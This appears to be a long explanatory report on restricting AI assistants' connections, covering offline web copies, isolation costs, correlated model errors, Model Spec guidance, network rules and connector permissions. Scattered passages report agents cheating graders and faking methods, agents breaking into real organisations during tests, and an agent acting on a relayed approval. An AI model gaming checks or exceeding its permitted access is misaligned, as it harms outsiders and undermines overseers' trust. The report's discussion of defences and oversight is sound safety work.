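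Once test questions are public, copies with answers can soon appear online. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how the benchmark's makers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it. They checked these questions by hand and removed any whose answers were easy to find. In the drug example, this method would have flagged the 20 questions with posted answers. The makers announced the final version in April 2025, but between mid-May and mid-June, Perplexity's agents found copies with answers for about 3.4% of the questions.

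Keeping the questions private delays this, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or correct. Wang and colleagues want developers to publish records of the agent's searches and the pages it visited, so that others can look for copied answers. But those records can contain the questions, and publishing them would put more of the benchmark online. A developer could instead give the full records to an independent reviewer and publish only a summary.

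**Graders that assess how the agent did the task** penalise only the shortcuts, so the agent can still search. The method in *The Verification Horizon* reduces the reward for the steps in which an agent used a known shortcut. In the arithmetic example, looking up the fix would no longer earn as much reward as repairing the bug. Of these remedies, only this one directly changes what is rewarded, so it is especially valuable during training. But a grader can miss a new shortcut, and penalising visible cheating may teach the model to cheat in ways the grader can't see.

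According to OpenAI, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had already found the answer by cheating. They wrongly assumed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended method, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also reward a model for stopping safely. Without such a reward, an agent that can't solve a task still has an incentive to fake both the answer and the method.

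## What does an assistant lose when its connections are limited?

Lacking outside sources hurts an assistant most on questions whose answers didn't exist when its developer trained it. It hurts less on other questions, and some connections help less than a user might expect.

### Accuracy and current information

In the medical test by Wang and colleagues, search raised the score of Alibaba's research agent by about 12 percentage points, but the agent still got most questions wrong. Search removed only about 17% of its errors, probably because hard medical questions require judgement as well as facts. Search should help more with short facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as a batch number or the date of a notice.

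Older tests can understate what an assistant loses without search. A model that has memorised some of the answers, as MiniMax M2.5 probably had with BrowseComp, still does fairly well when a developer switches search off. But its memory wouldn't help it answer questions about this week's product recalls. To measure what users lose, developers need to compare the same model with and without search on questions about events after its training.

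A model with a search tool also has to recognise when to use it. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* records one developer's small experiment, mostly with the old GPT-4o model. The model searched when asked for live data or about a recent event, but not when asked for a fixed fact. That is a sensible division, but the experiment counted searches, not correct answers. The model also tended to add a year from its training period to its queries, although the developer ran the test in 2026. An assistant that searches for a product recall using the wrong year may find nothing and wrongly reassure the user.

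Even a successful search may give the model very little to read. Resoneo (2026), a search-marketing firm, examined more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers captured in July and found that ChatGPT usually worked from a page's title, its address and about 200 characters of text. ChatGPT opened the page itself in just over one case in 80, and only in its slower "thinking" mode. Resoneo inferred this from outside the product, so the exact rate may be off, and OpenAI can change the system at any time.

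If the finding is roughly right, a user with a recalled medicine might do better with an assistant that has no connections. Two hundred characters could include the medicine's name and the date of the recall, but probably not a list of affected batches. If she finds the regulator's notice herself and pastes it in, the unconnected assistant can read all of it. She loses the time it takes to find the notice, and perhaps the chance of learning about a recall she had no reason to look for.

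An assistant that can't look up outside information may not know whether a drug has been recalled. A patient could lose far more if it guesses than if it admits that it doesn't know, because she might keep taking a recalled drug.

### How much is a second opinion worth?

The user might also want her assistant to ask models from two other companies the same question. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models fixed more of their mistakes after seeing unanimously correct answers. But the researchers knew which answers were correct, and the user doesn't. She will probably trust an answer more if all the models agree on it. How much more she should trust it depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

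*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the average rate was 60%. Random choices would have matched a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

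Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same underlying architecture. A user who wants an independent check should therefore prefer another company's model, but this helps less than she might hope. More accurate models, which she would most like to consult, also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

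Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they err independently and choose wrong options at random, both are right on 64% of the questions and share a wrong answer on 1.3%, so when they agree, they are wrong 2% of the time. The table adds the 60% matching rate from Helm, and then also assumes that the models tend to miss the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12% of them. All the numbers except the matching rate are invented.

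| Assumption | How often the models agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong options | 65.3% | 2.0% |
| Independent errors, but 60% of shared failures match | 66.4% | 3.6% |
| Both wrong on 12% of questions, and 60% of those match | 79.2% | 9.1% |

In the last row, a user who assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect one in 50 agreed answers to be wrong, but the true figure would be one in 11. Asking the second model still helps, because the first model alone is wrong one time in five. The models would also disagree on about 21% of questions, and checking those would catch 64% of the first model's errors.

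The similarity that Kim and colleagues found may partly come from flaws in the questions. If an answer key is wrong, two good models can both choose the right answer and appear to share an error. This would affect accurate models most, since a larger share of their apparent errors would be of this kind. The models in the study are also at least a year old, so a developer would need to repeat the measurement with current ones.

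Shared errors also matter when one model grades another, because the judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. In the Helm data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An assistant that asks a weaker model to check its work could therefore abandon a correct answer.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of that overlap is desirable, since all the employers had the same job description and a poor candidate should do badly with each of them.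 But if one employer's model misjudges an applicant, the models used by the other 19 may make the same mistake.

For the recall question, two models without search both lack the notice, so their agreement that the tablets are safe is almost no evidence that they are. Checking the regulator's website is more useful than asking either model. A second model is more helpful for checking something in the material it is given, such as whether the assistant compared the batch numbers correctly. This user therefore loses less without outside models than she would without the web, and she avoids disclosing her symptoms to another company.

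### What isolation costs researchers

OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement. It paused again in September, for eleven days according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, a French news report.

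Much of the work went into rebuilding the environments where models run. Any job that executes code written by a model now needs stronger isolation, and the network has to stay secure even if an attacker takes over one part of it. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permissions that had been left switched on. It gives no total in money or staff time, and it was improving its monitoring and alignment training in the same weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came from isolation. Some of the cost won't recur, because OpenAI only has to move a given job to a secure environment once.

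This is consistent with another OpenAI claim, reported by both ETV Bharat and Campbell, that models don't need the live internet for training or for most evaluation. Building a secure environment can be slow and expensive even if the models inside it learn just as well from saved pages.

UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows how training offline compares with training on the live web. Playtech.ro's *OpenAI își izolează modelele AI de internet în timpul antrenării* points out that a simulation can't reproduce everything about the real web. A model can practise searching and comparing sources on an offline copy, but it gets less practice with sites that change while it works, such as a pharmacy that sells its last box of a medicine before the model's order goes through. OpenAI could compare the two methods by training two copies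 of a much weaker model, one offline and one online, and giving both the same tasks on real websites.

The word "most" in OpenAI's claim allows for exceptions, and cyber tests are the most likely one. Software companies have isolated their test environments for a generation so that a mistake can't damage anyone else's systems. After models from at least three companies broke into real organisations during tests, some security specialists proposed connecting test environments to the internet. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports their argument that developers can't measure what a model can do without realistic conditions. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), the industry is looking for a way to run such tests without putting real companies and people at risk.

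The proposal is less reckless than it sounds, because some of the breaches happened when testers believed the connection was closed. Testers can limit and monitor a connection they know about. But when the AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access, the agents still took action against real people. If testers can build a convincing copy of the target, they should use that first.

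An air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside, goes further than any of these measures. Adler doubted that moving researchers into the data centres would be worthwhile for a company acting alone. If every developer had to do the same, the move would cost just as much, but no company would fall behind its rivals because of it.

Others think the loss is worth accepting. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) reports that more than 400 scientists signed an open letter calling for air gaps around advanced models with cyber capabilities until someone proves them safe. The letter covers only those models, so the demand is less restrictive than it first appears. But safety is very hard to prove, and a developer that accepted this condition might never reconnect a model.

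RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could use proven technology to build sealed data centres with data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. These centres would run finished models and protect them from foreign governments. RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Fixed software would be an especially poor fit for a research laboratory, where thousands of people keep changing the training environments. The proposal answers doubts about whether such a facility can be built, but does not resolve Adler's doubts about doing research in one.

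OpenAI's offline copy is a middle option, and the company had leaned toward this approach for some time. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older OpenAI post, calls "airgap" an underspecified term and prefers flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline.

### When does opening a connection pay?

A developer could try to decide whether to limit a product's connections by comparing the gains with the losses. All the numbers in this example are invented.

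Suppose an outside connection is worth an average of $0.05 to the user in each session, or $50,000 over a million sessions. Suppose also that one session in 10,000 contains hostile content, and that 10% of these attacks succeed. A million sessions would then include 100 attacks, ten of which would cause losses, so the connection is worth having only if the average loss is below $5,000.

A connection is worth opening only if the average loss from a successful attack is less than g ÷ (p × s), where g is the gain per session, p is the chance of meeting an attack and s is the chance that the attack succeeds. If better training reduces the success rate to 1%, the million sessions produce one loss instead of ten, and the limit rises to $50,000. A lower attack success rate can therefore justify opening a connection that was not worth the risk a year earlier.

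The result depends heavily on the average loss, which is the hardest of these numbers to know. If most successful attacks cost $1,000 but one in 10,000 costs $100 million because the attacker reaches a hospital's records or a company's payroll, those rare attacks add $10,000 to the average, twice the limit in the first version of the example. A developer that had run 100 million sessions would have seen about 1,000 successful attacks, with a 90% chance that none was disastrous. In that case, its records would show an average loss of $1,000, and the connection would appear to pay for itself easily.

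When developers let more people connect their mailboxes, planting hostile instructions becomes more profitable, so more attackers will do it. If the share of sessions that meet an attack rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, that cancels the benefit of cutting the success rate from 10% to 1%, and the limit is $5,000 again. Attackers will also look for victims with more to lose, which raises the average loss even if the success rate stays the same.

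Some losses, such as the invented tip to the Philadelphia police, happen without an attacker, so counting only attacks would leave them out.

Although the average gain is $0.05, most sessions may gain nothing from a connection, while a user who learns of a recall in time could gain far more. Suppose a tenth of the sessions account for 90% of the value. If the developer opens the connection only for those, it keeps $45,000 of the gain and, at the original rates, expects one loss instead of ten. The connection would then be worth opening unless the average loss exceeded $45,000. Choosing when to connect can therefore help almost as much as making attacks ten times less likely to succeed, as long as the developer can tell in advance which sessions need it.

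The calculation is most useful for finding which figure would change the decision, so that the developer knows what to measure first. None of the figures should be taken as an estimate for a real product.

### Who bears the loss

Users who find an assistant too limited can switch to a less restricted one. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that the American government should not ban models with cyber skills, because people who defend computer systems might then turn to Chinese and other models. The post is about what a model can do rather than what it can connect to, but users have the same reason to switch in both cases.

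A restriction can do more harm than good if even a small share of users switch to a less secure assistant. Gray Swan's tracker put the chance of compromise at 2.3% for one model and 94.3% for another. Suppose the developer of the first model closes a connection and stops every attack on the users who stay. If more than about one user in 40 leaves for the second model and meets the same attacks there, the restriction leads to more successful attacks than it prevents. A developer that measures only its own incidents would miss this and consider the restriction a complete success. These two models are the extremes, however, and most people who leave would choose something better than the worst product available.

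Restrictions can also shut out rivals. Suppose an assistant can consult only its developer's own search engine, shopping service and second model. The developer can defend each limit on security grounds, since it has tested its own services and knows who runs them. It also gains customers by keeping competitors out. A limit can improve security and benefit the developer commercially at the same time, so an outsider can't tell from the developer's motive whether the limit is justified.

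It would be more informative to see whether the developer publishes its conditions for a connection, applies them to its own services, and admits a rival that meets them. Even fair conditions may favour large companies, because a small search firm might not be able to afford the security tests. The user also loses if the only second opinion available comes from the same developer, because the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that it is more likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

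Offline copies of websites affect the people who publish them. A publisher that corrects an article cannot control when the correction reaches a stored copy, and an assistant may keep attributing the error to the publisher. The publisher may also lose a visit that a live search would have brought. But offline copies give small sites some protection from thousands of automated requests.

Many of those who benefit from a restriction aren't customers. Hugging Face didn't have to use an OpenAI product for OpenAI's models to break into its systems, and the Philadelphia police never agreed to take part in a test. Outsiders like these can't protect themselves by choosing a safer assistant, and they can't reward a careful developer.

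A developer that considers only its customers will therefore open too many connections. In the earlier example, the connection was worth opening if the average loss was below $5,000. Suppose the average loss is $8,000, of which $3,000 falls on the user and $5,000 on strangers. A developer that counts only the user's share will open the connection, although it does more harm than good overall. Liability for harm to strangers would make the developer count the other $5,000. A rule that applied to all developers would do the same, and would also address Adler's worry about one company paying for a safeguard while its rivals do not.

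### Partial measures

Most of these losses come from closing a connection completely, and developers have several ways to close it partly. For the user with the blood-pressure medicine, they compare like this:

| Measure | What she keeps | What she loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only live search | The regulator's current notice | Help with forms, orders and messages | Her query reveals her medicine, or a false page misleads the assistant |
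| Offline copy | Notices saved before she asked | Anything published since | The copy keeps an error that its publisher has corrected |
| Approval before each outside query | Any source she agrees to | Time and attention | She approves without reading |
| Live access to a short allowlist | The notice, if the regulator is on the list | Useful sites that nobody thought to add | Somebody plants false text on an approved site |

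Read-only search preserves most of the gain in accuracy, because answering a factual question rarely requires the assistant to submit anything. It suits an assistant that has no access to private accounts. The assistant can't place orders, however, so someone who wants a replacement will have to order it herself.

OpenAI already offers eligible ChatGPT workspaces a setting called "offline web search", according to a help page quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. The setting uses OpenAI's stored pages instead of searching the live web for each request. How much the user loses depends on how often OpenAI refreshes the pages. If it saved a drug regulator's site once a week, a new recall would be missing for three and a half days on average. That delay is harmless when someone asks how a drug works, but could be serious when they ask whether to take it tonight.

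For many questions, the difference between live and offline search may be smaller than it sounds. Peec AI's *ChatGPT caches pages instead of fetching them live* reports that ChatGPT serves many pages from storage even in ordinary use. The company, which studies how brands appear in AI answers, turned on ChatGPT's lockdown mode, which blocks live browsing, and asked for the latest homepages of several publishers. ChatGPT still returned them. This is good evidence that the stored copies exist, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT uses them when it can browse live.

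If the assistant asks the user before each query, she can see what it is about to send and remove details such as her dose and symptoms. Her review is much less likely to catch an attack, because she approves the query before anyone has read the page that comes back.

Approving requests also takes time. If her time is worth $18 an hour, ten seconds of it costs $0.05, which is the whole average gain from a session in the invented example. An agent that asks permission for each of 30 searches would cost her far more than it saved, and by the tenth request she would probably be approving them without looking. It makes more sense for the assistant to ask only before sending private details, spending money or contacting a person.

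Developers can also combine these measures. For medicine recalls, an assistant could answer general questions from an offline copy of web pages and read a few regulators' sites live, without being able to submit forms. If the user wanted to write to her pharmacist, the assistant could draft the message for her to send. She would get the current recall notice and keep most of the convenience. Instructions that a stranger planted on an ordinary website would reach the assistant only when the offline copy was next updated, and even then the stranger could steal little.

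## How is a restriction written down?

Suppose a developer wants its assistant to search stored web pages, read a few regulators' sites live, and never submit a form. The developer can put these limits in the model's instructions, build them into the product's settings, set them as network rules, or write them into a contract or company policy. Developers often use several of these at once, and the versions can conflict. When Irregular tested OpenAI's models in 2026, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the network allowed them to connect.

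Where a developer states a limit affects who can loosen it and what happens when a model doesn't keep to it.

| Where the limit is stated | Who can change it | What happens if the model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance to the model | The model's developer, and customers where the developer lets them | The action goes ahead unless another safeguard stops it |
| Product settings | The user, or an administrator at her workplace | The software refuses the action, if the setting controls the software |
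| Network rules | The engineers who run the network | The request never arrives |
| Contract or company policy | The parties to the contract, or the company's management | The action goes ahead, and people deal with it afterwards |

### Guidance to the model

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the product's users. Web pages, attached files and tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat a command on a web page as information about the page.

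Users can give some authority to outside text. If a programmer asks for a new feature, the model should normally follow her project's instructions for coding agents. The model has to judge how much authority each text has. An instruction file in the project folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in her downloads, and a random web page deserves none. If she might have intended an instruction but following it could do serious damage, the model should ask her.

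The 2025 edition also requires the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" before a long task. The scope covers what the model may try to do, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's example is a business trip to London with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings. The model must stay within the scope even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the deadline.

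OpenAI has since changed the document twice in under three months. In August 2026 it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). That section matters for an assistant that can't look up a recall and should say so. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address.

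The rule about scope still applies. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model must respect the London limits even if exceeding them would help. In another example, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and ChatGPT finds that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. It may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

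Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two editions and finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. He points to a new note that the model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that can't open a website therefore shouldn't ask another agent to open it. OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that, according to Claude Opus, it changes nothing in practice. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the rule now has clearer guidance on authorisation.

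The part of the rule that stays at the highest level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise. Mowshowitz wonders why this covers only side effects, when the direct effects could be just as real. The exception is also safe only if the person is right. If a mistake has left the network open and a tester sincerely tells the model that it is in a closed simulation, the rule no longer requires the caution that was needed.

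Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. However, the two companies want nearly the same behaviour when their models handle outside material. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in a search result or a shared email as information. It also wants Claude to stay within its assigned task and authority, and to report that it can't finish a task rather than undermine a safeguard.

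The constitution is more explicit about approvals from other agents. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action, and be wary of appeals to urgency. An agent that followed this would not have accepted "GO" and a six-minute deadline as permission in July. OpenAI's 2025 edition reaches a similar result less directly. It gives tool results no authority, and another agent's message will often arrive as a tool result. OpenAI is stricter about agents that the assistant itself recruits. The assistant may not create them without authorisation, and must make sure that they and any agents they recruit stay within the same scope and stop when told to.

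According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition of the guidelines. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model learns little from them about hard cases.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four popular agents that people run on their own computers and extend with software from strangers. These agents keep security guidance in text files that the model reads at the start. This is a more basic weakness, because text that arrives later can override the guidance. Guidance is still worth writing, because a developer can't list every doubtful case in advance and needs guidance to tell a model to ask when a request's purpose is unclear.

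### Product settings

A user can change a setting without retraining the model. As introduced by OpenAI in 2025, Codex's internet settings apply to one project environment at a time. Internet access is off by default. A user who turns it on can allow a preset list of common sites for software packages, add other sites, or allow all sites.

She can also limit the agent to certain types of request. Web software labels each request with a method. GET retrieves a page, while POST usually sends something, such as a completed form. Codex can restrict the agent to GET and two other methods meant for reading. This is a sensible default for an agent that only needs documentation, and it would stop many of the form submissions that caused trouble for Anthropic.

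A GET request can carry private information in the web address. In an example from the 2025 *Model Spec*, a user gives her income and social security number while asking about a tax credit. The model then finds a page with instructions to visit an address with both numbers filled in. A filter that checks only the request method would allow this request. OpenAI therefore counts a GET request that contains sensitive data as a side effect, and wants the model to look for a more trustworthy source.

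Anthropic chose a different default for the web version of Claude Code, launched in October 2025. The agent could reach a list of trusted sites from the start, mostly for packages and code, and users could narrow or widen the list. A programmer who never opens the settings gets a more useful agent than she would with Codex's default, but it may have more connections than she realises.

A product can also contain several connections with separate limits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a product with a terminal for running code, a visual browser and connectors to services such as Google Drive. It uses the phrase "limited network access" only for the terminal. A user who heard that the agent had limited network access might wrongly assume that the limit applied to its browser too.

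ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in February 2026, restricts many of these connections with one setting. OpenAI built it for people at unusual risk of attack, such as executives at prominent organisations. It limits browsing to stored pages and turns off features that OpenAI can't guarantee will keep data from leaving. In a workplace, an administrator decides who has it and which connected apps remain available. Employees then don't have to think about each connection, but they may be unable to open one they need.

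A setting's effect on the system determines whether the restriction still works when the model ignores it. Turning off web search might remove the search tool from the model's list, block network access, or just add a sentence to the model's instructions. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could also bypass the check. The documentation for a setting should explain where the check runs, because users can't tell from the setting's label.

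### Network rules

OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* lists egress controls (limits on outgoing traffic) among the foundations of its security, but gives no details of the rules. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives specific rules for agents that help run a company's computer systems. They block all incoming and outgoing traffic by default, then allow three destinations: the service that translates site names into numerical addresses, the model itself, and a gateway through which the agent must make every other request.

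When a system refuses access by default, any site the engineers forget stays closed, whereas a list of forbidden sites would leave it open. Useful sites also stay closed until somebody adds them to the permitted list. Podala Narasimha recommends listing sites by name, because a site's numerical addresses change.

A simple filter can't distinguish the regulator's recall page from its complaint form, because most web traffic is encrypted and only the site's name is visible to the filter. To treat reading and sending differently, the developer needs an inspecting intermediary, a program that decrypts and inspects each request before passing it on or blocking it. Any private information in those requests is exposed to the program, so the developer has to protect it and decide what it may store.

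An intermediary can also apply rules that depend on the content of a request. Claude Code's web version sends its requests to code-hosting sites through an intermediary that checks whether the agent is changing only the branch of the project it is working on. In Podala Narasimha's design, an agent may change how many copies of a program are running but may not reduce the number to zero. The system that carries out the change enforces this rule itself, so the rule still applies if an agent finds a way around the gateway.

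The paper doesn't measure how many attacks these rules would stop or how much they would slow an agent down. Its central assumption is still useful for engineers designing safeguards. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent does, and requires each safeguard to work anyway. A safeguard that can stop a hijacked agent from taking an action should also stop the agent from taking that action by mistake.

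OpenAI's October 2026 requirement that its limits hold against sustained attempts to breach them follows the same principle. An engineer should therefore phrase a rule as a statement about the network, which the engineers are responsible for keeping true, such as "No request from this machine reaches a destination outside the list, whatever code the machine runs." A model that keeps trying can break a rule about its own behavior, such as "The model will not use the internet."

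The principle works best when the model needs little from outside, such as when it trains on an offline copy of the web. It is harder to apply to an assistant that reads a user's mail and writes replies, because a harmful message can leave by the same permitted route as a useful one. The developer can strictly limit who receives the messages but has to rely on other safeguards for what they contain.

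### Permissions for connected tools

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking agents to tools. The protocol defines how the agent and the connector exchange messages, but leaves permissions to the software around them. Many connectors run on the user's computer with the same privileges as the agent, so a connector that looks up places on a map may also be able to read the user's private files.

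*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) borrows a solution from Android, where an app has to declare that it needs the camera or the contacts. Each connector gets a manifest, a list of the files, network destinations and other resources it needs. A separate program runs the connector and blocks access to everything else. If a map connector's manifest lists only the map company's server, the connector can't send data to a different one. Developers don't have to rewrite the connector, and the blocking doesn't depend on the model detecting a problem.

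Writing manifests by hand for thousands of connectors would be slow, so Bühler and colleagues generated them automatically from the connectors' code. They collected 296 of the most popular connectors and sent 96 manifests to the developers for review. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of them correct without changes, and confirmed that the system's vocabulary covered every permission their connectors needed. When the researchers ran several malicious connectors, the system blocked most of the threats. It added 0.6 milliseconds on average, too little for a user to notice.

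The accuracy figure is good for a first draft but too low to justify skipping the review. If errors are independent, someone who installs five connectors has about a one in three chance of getting five correct manifests. If a manifest leaves out a needed permission, the connector will break and the user will probably complain, but an unnecessary permission causes no visible problem and could remain for years. The figure also excludes developers who never answered, and they may maintain their connectors less carefully.

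Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that no such system can stop misuse of a permission it has granted, such as a mail connector's permission to send mail. They also leave out attacks that change only the model's conclusions. For example, a connector could return a false batch number without violating its manifest.

### Contracts and company policy

Software can control what leaves the developer's network but not what another company does with it afterwards. If an assistant sends a question to an outside model, only an agreement with that model's provider can limit how long the provider keeps the question or stop the provider from training on it. Agreements can also restrict how the developer uses the model's answers. OpenAI's business terms, for example, bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models.

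The model isn't a party to the agreement and may have no information about it. If the model sends a question to the wrong provider, the injured party can have a claim for damages, but the question can't be taken back. The developer therefore needs to implement the agreement's terms as a setting or network rule wherever it can, such as an allowlist containing only providers that have signed.

A company policy applies to the developer's own staff. In August 2026 OpenAI committed to adapting its safeguards to each model's capabilities, operating environment and level of risk. This leaves room for judgement, which a company needs when its models change every few months. But an outsider can't tell from the commitment whether a particular connection is open, and management can change the policy without anyone else's agreement. The commitment would be easier to hold the company to if it included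 a list of connections and the name of the person who can change them.

### A one-page specification

A developer can list a product's limits on one page and then decide how to enforce each one. The page below is for an imaginary office assistant in a limited preview.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | The assistant answers questions and drafts text and code for 500 invited users. It may not submit forms, buy anything or contact anyone. |
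| 2. Permitted sources | It may search the developer's stored web copy, which the developer refreshes every week. It may read live pages on the ten sites in Annex A, which include medicine regulators and publishers of software documentation. The network refuses every other destination. |
| 3. Permitted models | It may consult one other model, the reviewer, which runs on the developer's own servers. It may not contact any other model or any other running copy of itself. |
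| 4. Data that may not leave | Material that the user supplies may not leave the developer's servers in any form, including in a search query or a web address. |
| 5. User consent | The assistant asks before it shows a user's document to the reviewer. Consent covers one request and cannot widen clauses 2 to 4. |
| 6. Logging | The network gateway records the time and destination of every outgoing request and the clause that allows it. The developer keeps these records for 90 days. |
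| 7. Owner | The head of the preview owns this page. Only she can approve an exception, in writing, with an end date no more than 14 days away. |
| 8. Review date | 31 January 2027. If the owner hasn't renewed the page by then, the live access in clause 2 closes. |

This looks fairly complete, but ordinary requests soon expose problems with it.

A user asks whether the manufacturer has recalled her blood-pressure medicine this week. Under clause 2, the assistant should read the live notice on the regulator's site, because the stored copy may be up to a week old. But to find the notice, it has to search for the medicine's name, which the user supplied, and clause 4 bars it from sending material she supplies in a search query. Read literally, clause 4 prevents the assistant from looking up almost anything she asks about.

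Clause 1 causes a problem here too, because a search box is technically a form. If an engineer enforced the clause by blocking POST requests, the assistant could search a regulator's site whose search box uses GET, but not one whose search box uses POST. The user would find that the assistant worked for some medicines and not others.

The next user attaches a confidential supply contract and wants a second opinion on its liability terms. Clause 3 lets the assistant consult the reviewer, but clause 5 requires it to ask the user first. If she wants an opinion from another company's model, clause 3 forbids it even if she consents. The assistant can still give its own analysis and explain why it won't send the contract elsewhere.

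The wording leaves several questions open. If the developer rents its servers from a cloud company, it is unclear whether they count as its "own" under clause 3. It is also unclear whether the assistant may search a live site for "liability capped at 12 months' fees" without sending the contract itself, since the phrase comes from the contract but also appears in thousands of others. Nor is it clear whose consent clause 5 requires. The user can click "yes", but the contract may oblige her employer to keep it confidential, and she may have no authority to waive that.

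The last user, a programmer, asks how a function works in the newest version of a software library. If the library's documentation is on one of the ten sites, clause 2 allows the assistant to read it live. Otherwise the assistant can use the stored copy, and should mention the page's date in case the function has changed since.

The word "sites" is ambiguous here. Many projects publish their documentation on a shared hosting service, where anybody can open an account. If Annex A lists the whole service, the assistant can read pages written by strangers as well as the library's manual. The manual may also tell readers to install a package. The assistant can tell the programmer about this instruction, but clause 2 would block it from downloading the package itself unless the package's source was on the list.

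The owner could revise the page like this:

| Clause | Words that caused trouble | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "submit forms" | It may not create, change or delete anything on another system. It may use a site's search box. |
| 2 | "sites" | It may read pages whose full addresses begin with an entry in Annex A. |
| 3 | "own servers" | The reviewer runs in the developer's account with the cloud company named in Annex B, which may not keep or read requests. |
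| 4 | "Material that the user supplies" | The user's files, quotations from them, and details that identify a person or organisation may not leave. The names of products and general terms may. |
| 5 | "Consent" | For a document marked confidential, consent must come from the user's employer. |

The revised clauses need different kinds of enforcement. Clause 2 can become a network rule, although the intermediary has to decrypt traffic to see full addresses. Clause 5 needs a setting that an employer's administrator controls, and clause 3 now depends partly on a contract with the cloud company. Clause 4 is the hardest to enforce. Software can recognise an exact quotation from a file, but deciding whether a paraphrase identifies an organisation takes judgement, so the developer has to rely partly on guidance to the model. The developer could set a firmer boundary by removing all the assistant's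 live access for the rest of any session in which a user attaches a confidential file.

### Common faults

"No internet" is probably the most common phrase in descriptions of these restrictions. It can mean that the model has no browsing tool, that its code can't open connections, or that its machine has no route to the outside at all. In Codex's 2025 design, the agent had no internet access by default while it worked, but the script that prepared its environment could still download software. Anyone who writes "no internet" should therefore list the channels that remain open and name the stage of the work the phrase applies to.

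People who write specifications also tend to think about destinations outside the company and forget the services agents share inside it. Two agents with no internet access can still exchange messages if both can write to the same file store. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because a sandbox reused across users can pass material between them. In the imaginary preview, clause 3 forbids the assistant from contacting other copies of itself, but the clause is only guidance unless somebody checks the shared storage.

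A connector can also change after approval. Bühler and colleagues describe connectors that behave well until users trust them, then change the description the model reads. An approval should therefore specify a version and expire when the version changes.

Exceptions cause trouble when they have no end date. Suppose a team grants one exception a week, and each is needed for two weeks. About two are open at any time if they have end dates, but otherwise 52 are open after a year, and the engineers who asked for the early ones may have left. Nobody will want to close a connection whose purpose they don't know, in case something important depends on it. If each exception closes automatically unless its owner renews it, the people who still need it have a reason to explain why.

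## How do developers and outsiders check that a restriction holds?

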